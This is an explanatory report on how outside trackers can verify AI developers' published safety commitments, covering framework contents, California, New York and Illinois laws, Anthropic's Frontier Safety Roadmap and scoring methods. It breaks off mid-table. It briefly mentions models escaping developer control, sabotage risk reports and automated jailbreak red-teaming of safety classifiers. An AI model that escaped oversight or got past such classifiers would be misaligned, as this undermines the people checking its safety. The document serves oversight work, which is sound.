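# Independent trackers that verify AI safety commitments without seeing or publishing internal plans

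## What AI developers have promised, and three ways to check it from outside

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publicly sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models escaping their developer's control. Most of the leading developers have published a framework, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to follow theirs. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether they do, because the companies keep the records that would show this private, including test results, security plans, work schedules and notes from the meetings where they approved releases.

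A tracker is an outside body that reports whether a developer kept its commitments, which are its stated promises to do or not do something. The tracker does not publish the internal plans behind those commitments. How much it can establish depends first on what the developer promised.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise: if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before continuing. The frameworks have developed a fairly standard set of parts around that promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and counts how many contain each part.

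| Part | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at stated points, such as before release | 9 |
| Security of model weights | To keep outsiders from taking the learned numbers that make up the model | 11 |
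| Deployment safeguards | To keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | To stop building it, for the same reason | 8 |
| Accountability | To set up internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the framework from time to time | 12 |

METR counted whether a part is there, not how strong it is. The accountability row, for one, covers intentions.

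Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each kind of risk it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) make a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal committee approves the threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) behind the thresholds.

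Nearly every step of this process happens inside the company. The public can read the threshold and see, some months later, that a model has come out, but it can't see how hard the testers pushed the model, how close the result came to the threshold, or what state the safeguards were in when someone approved the release.

### From a voluntary practice to a legal duty

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The practice spread in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later.

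The signatories of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. In paragraph VII they promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their own frameworks, so on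 a literal reading a company can comply by explaining that no outsiders take part.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline set for the French summit, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, also counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year.

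METR's December figure is the most recent full count. Since then, companies have changed the documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated fuller frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy the most. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February and May 2026, followed by version 3.4. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept to its policy must first establish which version was in force at the time.

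Three American states have turned the voluntary practice into a legal duty. California was first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). This duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten listed topics. The developer must also publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not have to hire an auditor.

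New York's amended RAISE Act shares California's core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026). Latham & Watkins reads the act as not requiring an audit either (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

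Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but under the official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a framework and begin complying with it. They must also retain an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

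The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with it. Developers who sign the Code commit, among other things, to defining measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The newest promise has no legal force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, for its AI arm xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and an independent board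 committee that receives both reports. The Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in early December the signatories agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027.

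An outsider could check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but that alone doesn't show that the assessment is rigorous. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would presumably benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the objection is sound. The Illinois legislature had already dealt with part of it. Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

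### Why the plans stay private

Developers have good reasons to keep their working plans private, and lawmakers have accepted most of them. California and Illinois both let a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A detailed schedule of safety tests would also show rivals when new models are coming. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may have to spell out which steps are difficult.

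Legal exposure is probably also a strong reason for vagueness. Under SB 53, a developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt from the ban on misleading statements, but the exemption does not apply to the duty to comply. A state attorney general may therefore use any precise sentence a developer publishes against it. In Illinois, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Making promises legally binding thus likely gives companies a reason to promise vaguely and keep the specifics in an internal document.

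A company that has fallen behind could use any of these reasons to hide it, and outsiders couldn't tell that redaction from an honest one. Both states try to limit the problem by requiring the developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

Outsiders have reason to want more than a company's word. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a "persistent gap" between the governance frameworks that companies publish and what the companies actually do. The developer usually builds the model, tests it and judges the test, and customers and regulators rely on that judgement. A company that delays a release to finish its safety work would also like to know whether competitors are skipping theirs, because it loses ground to those that do. California's legislators complained in the preamble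 to SB 53 that developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

### Three arrangements

Checking a developer "without internal plans" can mean that the checker never sees the plans, or that it sees them but doesn't publish them. A checker that never sees the plans can show readers all of its evidence, though that evidence may be thin. If the checker has seen them, it may have excellent evidence that readers have to take on trust.

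Suppose a restaurant with secret recipes promises that its kitchen will be peanut-free by June 1, and a customer with a peanut allergy wants to know whether to believe it.

A *public-evidence tracker* checks AI developers' commitments using only what anyone can see, and publishes what it finds. It is like a local food writer who can read the menu, look at the crates on the pavement on delivery day and order the satay, but has no right to enter the kitchen.

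A *confidential monitor* sees a developer's internal material under a promise of secrecy and publishes only a verdict or a summary. It works like a food inspector who reads a kitchen's recipes in confidence, checks the cupboards, and posts only whether the kitchen is peanut-free yet.

The owner can instead write down in March which recipes he will change and when, and leave the paper in a sealed envelope with a notary until June. This is a *sealed plan*, fixed and dated in advance so that he can later show he did not alter it. Nobody learns the recipes in the meantime, and he cannot secretly replace an ambitious plan with an easy one in May. A developer can use cryptography in place of the notary.

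Each method has a weakness. A tracker that relies on public information cannot check what a developer keeps private. An inspector with inside access sees only what the developer chooses to show, and the public must trust the inspector. A sealed plan can later prove what the developer intended, but someone still has to examine the developer's work to learn whether it followed the plan.

METR's list of Seoul signatories is public-evidence tracking at its simplest. The companies promised to publish a document by a certain date, and anyone with a browser can see who did. The Illinois auditor will be close to a confidential monitor by statute. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may forbid note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report the developer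 publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and the state's attorney general gets the redacted copy too. Under the White House Accord the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. An auditor of that kind becomes a tracker only if somebody publishes a result. (Some developers have also offered to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company for a period.)

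### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance means a developer does what it wrote in its own framework, and adequacy means doing so would keep risk acceptably low. A developer can comply with an inadequate framework or fail to comply with an adequate one.

The Canadian developer Cohere is one example. Its framework, as METR summarises it, covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Cohere could follow its framework fully, and a tracker could truthfully report full compliance, without anyone having checked whether the company's models could help make a biological weapon. Such a policy may be sensible for a developer whose models are far from dangerous, but the tracker would report the same result if the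 models were dangerous or close to it.

A company can also change its framework and stay compliant throughout. Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Continuing without those safeguards would have broken the policy in January, but not in March if the company had no significant lead over its competitors. A record of compliance does not show whether the new policy is wiser than the old one.

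A developer could instead publish a demanding framework, with measurable thresholds and outside tests before every release, and then skip the tests when a rival is about to launch. Someone who graded only the document would give it high marks and miss the failure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and the best reached 34%. The scores are fairly discouraging evidence about whether the frameworks are adequate, but they don't show whether the companies keep the promises they made.

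Lawmakers have so far concentrated on compliance. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements, describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor is not required to judge whether the thresholds are set at the right level. A developer could therefore pass with the weakest framework in the industry, provided that the framework covers the ten topics and the developer follows it.

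## What makes a safety commitment checkable

Before a tracker can report that a developer kept a promise, somebody has to know what breaking it would look like. For many sentences in safety frameworks nobody does, however sincerely the company meant them. A commitment is checkable if it has:

1. a named action, so that people agree on what the developer is supposed to do
2. a date by which it must happen, or an event that triggers it
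3. a test of completion, which separates finished work from nearly finished work
4. evidence that someone other than the developer can inspect
5. a rule for revisions, which settles what becomes of the old promise when the developer changes it

A milestone, meaning a commitment with a date and a stated test of completion, can still lack inspectable evidence or a rule for revisions.

### What fails when a condition is missing

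Anthropic keeps old versions of its policies online and logs the changes, so its documents show each kind of failure fairly clearly.

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it broadly expects to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI". The sentence doesn't specify any practices, so almost any safety work would satisfy it, and a tracker could not point to any missing work as a breach.

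A tracker can't mark a commitment as overdue if the commitment has no deadline. Anthropic, for example, says only that it plans to publish a longer blog post about its automated attacks on its own safeguards "in the future".

The lack of a clear test is harder to spot. One of Anthropic's current goals for its internal AI work is titled "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state", and any single step in that direction would satisfy the title. The text under it is firmer, since Anthropic aims to keep centralised records of all its critical development activities, but Anthropic decides which activities are critical.

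If only the developer can inspect the evidence, outsiders must take its word that it kept a promise, however precise the promise is. For example, a restaurant owner who promises to write himself a memo about peanuts by April 1 has named an action, a date and a test, but even if he writes the memo, his customers can't confirm it.

An episode from 2024 shows why a rule on revisions is needed. Anthropic's policy then required a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the extra days had allowed better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The change may have been sensible, but a tracker that judged the same tests by the new policy would have found them almost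 three months early.

The review listed other shortfalls, including tests that had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Outsiders learned of this because Anthropic told them.

### If-then commitments

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which have a trigger instead of a date. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm "unless" the company has measures in place that keep the risks acceptable.

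An if-then commitment requires safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Developers tie the safeguards to a threshold because nobody knows when a model will be able to help make a biological weapon, so a fixed date would come too early or too late. But an if-then commitment is harder to check than a dated one. A developer breaks it only if a model crosses the threshold while the safeguards are missing, so a developer that has built no safeguards has still kept its promise if no model has crossed the threshold. A tracker therefore has to establish both whether a model crossed the threshold and what state the safeguards were in, and usually only the developer knows either.

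Whether a commitment has been triggered is often a matter of judgement as well. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company later gave this problem as one reason for rewriting its policy. Crossing a threshold would have brought costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

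More careful wording can fix part of this. Version 3.0 of the policy set a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement in version 3.1. Version 3.4 includes a worked example. If developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years compound to 9 × 9 = 81, so to meet the threshold a model would have to make possible roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year. That is a much better trigger, although the data needed to measure it would still be held inside the company.

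An if-then commitment can also have an exception broad enough to cancel it. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in Anthropic's older policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. All of the policy's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though many readers took the promise to pause as binding. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a complaint that Anthropic had presented its policy misleadingly, because the text never strictly required a pause.

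Some if-then commitments are easy to check. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It released Opus 4.6 and published the report in February 2026. "Clearly more capable" leaves some room for argument, but anyone could confirm that both the model and the report had been released.

### Words that defeat a check

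"May" grants permission, so a developer that writes that it "may" do something is consistent whether or not it does it. A developer that writes "aim" or "strive" commits only to making an effort. The White House Accord's signatories need only "aim" for a board committee's review by the end of January 2027, so a company whose committee first meets in March could truthfully say it had aimed for January.

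The most important commitment that Anthropic's policy words with "strive" concerns revisions to the policy itself. The company writes that it will strive to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it is unable to achieve them. To show a breach, a tracker would have to establish that a change made a goal easier, that Anthropic couldn't have met the old version, that it had no other reason for the change, and that it hadn't tried hard enough to avoid it. A careful reader can often determine whether a goal got easier, but the other three points depend on motives and on meetings that no outsider attended.

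Developers can also write a promise that almost any outcome satisfies. For example, Anthropic has promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Outsiders can check this quickly, and Anthropic would break the promise only by publishing neither. The promise has some value because it prevents the company from quietly dropping the subject, but trackers shouldn't record it as a promise to publish the proposal.

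### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, lists the company's goals in security, prevention of misuse, alignment (making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord) and policy. It is a useful test case because Anthropic publishes the goals with their dates, grades itself on them and archives the old wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which the company will openly grade its progress. Anthropic did commit to maintaining the list, reporting whether it achieves the goals, and setting new ones when it does. It must also discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers of its models that outside reviewers sometimes examine. Anthropic can therefore drop a goal without breaking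 its policy only if it does so openly.

Anthropic publishes a redacted version, which it says leaves out sensitive intellectual property and details that would reveal too much to attackers about its current protections. The full text goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. This gives outsiders a little protection, because many staff would be able to see that a public claim was false, and they have an internal channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Outsiders still have no way to notice changes to the redacted passages.

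The table combines the live list as of late November 2026 with Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*. Anthropic set most of the goals on February 19, 2026, the dates for the two security projects on April 2, and the last two policy goals on October 19.

| Goal | Original date | Later changes | Anthropic's own grade | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two specific projects took its place | Complete | No |
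| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | No new goal followed | Complete | No |
| Secure research environment, Phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | New date: September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | No |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a specific model | September 30, 2026 | New name | "Broadly achieved" | No |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Complete | Yes |
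| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | New wording in July, retirement on October 19 | None | In part |
| Outperform human attackers in testing safeguards | January 1, 2027 | None | Complete, three months early | No |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Probably not |
| Records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Probably not |
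| Security improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Two more areas in October | Open | Probably not |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | None | Open | Yes |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI, or an explanation | January 15, 2027 | None | Open | Yes |

Anthropic set eight goals in February. It counts four as complete, has retired one, is still working on three, and has graded none as missed.

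### The record behind the grades

The data-retention goal concerned how long Anthropic keeps records of what customers do with its models. Anthropic promises some customers that it will keep no records, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. It finished an internal report on this on March 29, 2026, three days before the deadline, and sent it to its leadership. It had also promised that within six weeks it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and on May 5 it announced that it wouldn't. It explained that it was already starting a large project on data retention and did not think another dated goal would help.

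Anthropic did everything in the detailed wording of this promise. In the summary above that wording, the company went further and said it would complete the analysis and set new goals based on it. A tracker that scored the summary would find half of it undone. Either way, the public never learned what the report found, and a project with no date replaced the original dated goal.

The secure research environment is a small-scale trial of what daily work would be like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Phase 1 was to be an inventory of the parts needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On May 5, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic postponed it to September 30, saying it was putting the staff and money into broader security improvements that would do more good. It also said it had doubts that isolated networks were feasible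 within the next year or two.

In October Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss in productivity, but had not focused on physical security controls, "in favor of other work". The grade is fairly defensible, because physical controls were in the description of the whole project but not in the definition of Phase 1, and a working prototype is more than Phase 1 required. But a reader can't tell from "broadly" which components Anthropic considered substantive, or whether it finished the analysis of timelines.

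The project's date also shows why a tracker should keep its own copies. On July 29 Anthropic corrected what it called a typing error: its page had given September 15 as the deadline for Phase 1, when the right date was September 30. A correction that gives a company two more weeks deserves a second look. In a copy of the page from June, Anthropic had September 15 in the heading and September 30 in the log entry of May 5, so the explanation holds up. (Sealing the plan in advance would have settled the matter without anyone having to save a web page.)

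Anthropic gave the most evidence for its goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all of those people together. It built an automated system and compared it with the human submissions on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Across those 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

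These results are strong if they are right, and somebody else could repeat the stated comparison. But they don't fully show that Anthropic met its original goal. That goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison covers only biological weapons. The original test was also whether the internal findings were more substantial "in aggregate". Beating the best submission on every question is good evidence of that, but a crowd of attackers might still find a wider variety of jailbreaks than one system does. Anthropic itself judged the test and has not yet published the longer account it plans.

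The goal about Claude's Constitution had the least clear outcome. The Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. By October 1, the company aimed to be keeping the public text consistent with the version it trains on, checking its training data against the text, and thoroughly testing its own arguments that Claude is safe. On October 19, it retired the goal "in its current form".

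Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution public and up to date. It said it had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked a representative sample of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing so routinely. An outsider can confirm that the Constitution is public but not that it matches the internal text. In July, Anthropic had also changed the deadline for updating the public text from within 90 days of relevant internal updates to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. The company called this a clarification, but it makes the deadline later because a model is deployed some time after the text it was trained on is written.

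Outside evidence can help a developer, as Anthropic's policy goal shows. Anthropic had promised a set of proposals for governments by July 1 and recorded in its log on July 8 that its Advanced AI Framework met the goal. The framework, presented in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would give governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported that the framework was published on June 10, three weeks before the deadline. Someone who read only the log might conclude that the framework was a week late.

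Anthropic's next deadline is December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators. It should cover who funds them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Anthropic still listed the goal as open in late November. On November 30 its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay with an early outline of possible legislation. Embedded evaluators are one of its five principles, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes them as independent evaluators with "employee-like access". As of December 4, Anthropic had apparently not counted the essay toward the goal. If it does, a tracker can check whether the essay covers the three promised subjects and decide whether an outline counts as a proposal.

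### How to score a goal that has moved

A tracker could judge every goal by its current wording. The tests that finished three days late in 2024 would then count as early, and a developer could never miss anything as long as it edited its page in time. It could also treat every moved date as a miss. That would punish Anthropic for openly shifting staff to security work that it considered more urgent, and it would teach other developers to set easy dates or none. A better rule keeps the original promise on the record and gives the new one its own verdict:

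- On the day a goal appears, save its wording and date, and divide it into parts if it has several.
- Record a part as met if outside evidence shows that the developer finished it by the date then in force, and give the original date next to it.
- Record it as revised if the developer publicly changed the date or the test before the deadline. Judge the new version when it falls due.
- Record it as missed if the deadline passed with the work unfinished and no public change. Retiring or rewording the goal afterwards doesn't alter this.
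- Record "could not be determined" if the only evidence is the developer's own statement, and print the developer's grade beside it.

Under this rule, a change that makes a goal easier to meet is a revision, even if the developer calls it a clarification. The tracker records the developer's reasons but doesn't consider them in its verdict, because it can't see motives.

Anthropic met its July 1 goal for policy proposals. It revised the deadline for Phase 1 of the secure research environment by 138 days. It could not be determined whether Anthropic then finished that phase, and the words "broadly achieved" are printed beside that finding. Under the Constitution goal, Anthropic missed the thorough testing of safety arguments, since the company says it did less than it had intended and retired the goal only after the deadline. It could not be determined whether the public text matches the internal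 one.

A developer could exploit the rule by moving each deadline the day before it arrives. Requiring a month's notice would stop that, but it would also have counted Anthropic's May 5 change as a miss, which seems harsh for a postponement that the company announced and explained. It's probably enough to show how many times a date has moved and by how many days in total, so that readers can judge repeated postponements for themselves.

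The rule will also often return "could not be determined." That result is accurate, and it gives a developer some reason to let someone in to look. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments among the things embedded evaluators can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's. Someone with that access could presumably ask to see the data-retention report and settle the question in an afternoon.

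### The dispute over non-binding goals

Critics doubt that goals of this kind are worth much. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the policy depends entirely on trust in the company. The older policy was supposed to make the company keep its promises even when that became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't.

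He also wonders whether Anthropic avoids the word "commitment" so that the new state laws won't apply. He offers no evidence of that motive. But Anthropic says it handles requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents, so the state probably couldn't enforce a date in the Roadmap.

Anthropic defends public goals as a "forcing function". Many of these goals need several departments to work together, sometimes against the company's commercial priorities, and a published date makes that easier to organise. Anthropic believes its earlier policy worked this way when the company had to prepare stronger safeguards.

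Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also point out that the old policy referred to higher levels of safeguards without clearly defining them, while the Roadmap's concrete near-term goals make progress easier to assess. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they suggest that it could at least have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the goals.

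The first ten months provide some evidence for both sides. Anthropic published several facts it could have withheld, such as the neglected physical controls and the testing that fell short of its plans, and without the Roadmap a tracker would have had little reason to ask about either. But the goal Anthropic came closest to failing is also the one it retired without a grade. The goals are worth tracking if someone other than Anthropic grades them.

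Williams and Freund hope that other developers will publish roadmaps too. METR did not find a list of dated goals among the common parts of the twelve frameworks of December 2025. An outsider can check the dated promises that other developers made in Seoul and in the White House Accord, but those set deadlines for publishing a document and hiring a firm, not for any technical safety work.

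## Checking commitments from public evidence alone

AI companies agreed in Seoul to a deadline of February 10, 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported which of them had met it. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker covered the sixteen original signatories. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of their commitments. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

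An early version of METR's list of published policies includes Meta's framework and a draft from xAI, so both companies would have passed a test that required only that a document exist. The Midas Project also judged the documents' content, and it criticised even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague risk thresholds. Its grades are now out of date because several of these companies have since published or rewritten their frameworks. But any tracker that relies on public evidence has to choose between a lenient and a strict reading of each promise, and that choice can change the result as much as the companies' actions can.

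### From a promise to a score

The fullest public account of the method comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the Biden White House had secured, fifteen of the companies signing in 2023 and Apple in 2024. In one of the commitments, the companies promised among other things to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A tracker can turn a phrase like that into a score in eight steps:

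1. List the promises. Copy the exact words, with the date and the names of the companies that agreed to them.
2. Split each promise into indicators, which are questions with a yes or no answer. Wang and colleagues drew 30 indicators from the eight commitments, and one of them asked whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams.
3. Set the evidence rules. To earn a yes on that indicator, a company had to name such a team, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
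4. Search for evidence on every company and every indicator, which in this case meant 480 searches. The researchers read company documents and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find others.
5. Invite the company to reply, since it may know of a document that the search missed. Wang and colleagues relied on published documents alone, but the Future of Life Institute emails companies a survey for its AI Safety Index. The 2026 version had 35 questions on matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers.
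6. Score. Two members of Wang's team scored every indicator independently and had to back each score with a source and a quotation.
7. Archive the evidence, including old versions of documents that a company later replaces.
8. Update the scores when companies publish something new, and print a date beside each one.

Of the sixteen companies, only Google and Inflection received a yes for trust and safety teams. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not.

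Even with careful rules, scoring takes a good deal of judgement. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 yes-or-no answers, almost a quarter. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed each disagreement until it reached a final score, but a gap of a few points between two companies probably doesn't mean much.

A tracker's rules on evidence also determine which kinds of failure it can detect. Wang and colleagues accepted only what a company had deliberately published about itself by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This treats companies equally, because each controls what counts toward its score. But it also means that a company would not have lost a point if a newspaper had shown it was breaking its promise. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct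 conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A yes in this study means that the company took some documented step toward the promise. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%, and the average across all the companies studied was about 53%. The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. These companies may keep more of their promises than the others, or just publish more about themselves.

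Archiving matters because a company can remove the part of a document that a tracker would have checked. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Nobody could learn this from the final version alone. (The Midas Project runs a separate site, Watchtower, that follows changes to AI companies' policies.)

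Small trackers struggle to stay up to date. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 as an unfunded one-person project. It combines a scorecard with a separate page that lists the companies' commitments. He rebuilt the scorecard in 2025, but wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site on September 15, 2025, before California's law took effect and before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the scores are out of date. The site is still a useful archive, and the institute uses its list of safety research, but had to add the later papers itself.

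### Grading the text, the practice or the promise

The main trackers measure rather different things, although readers may take all of them as answers to whether AI companies do as they promise.

| Tracker | What it grades | Evidence up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Whether 16 signatories publicly fulfilled the Seoul commitments | February 2025 | 10 fell short |
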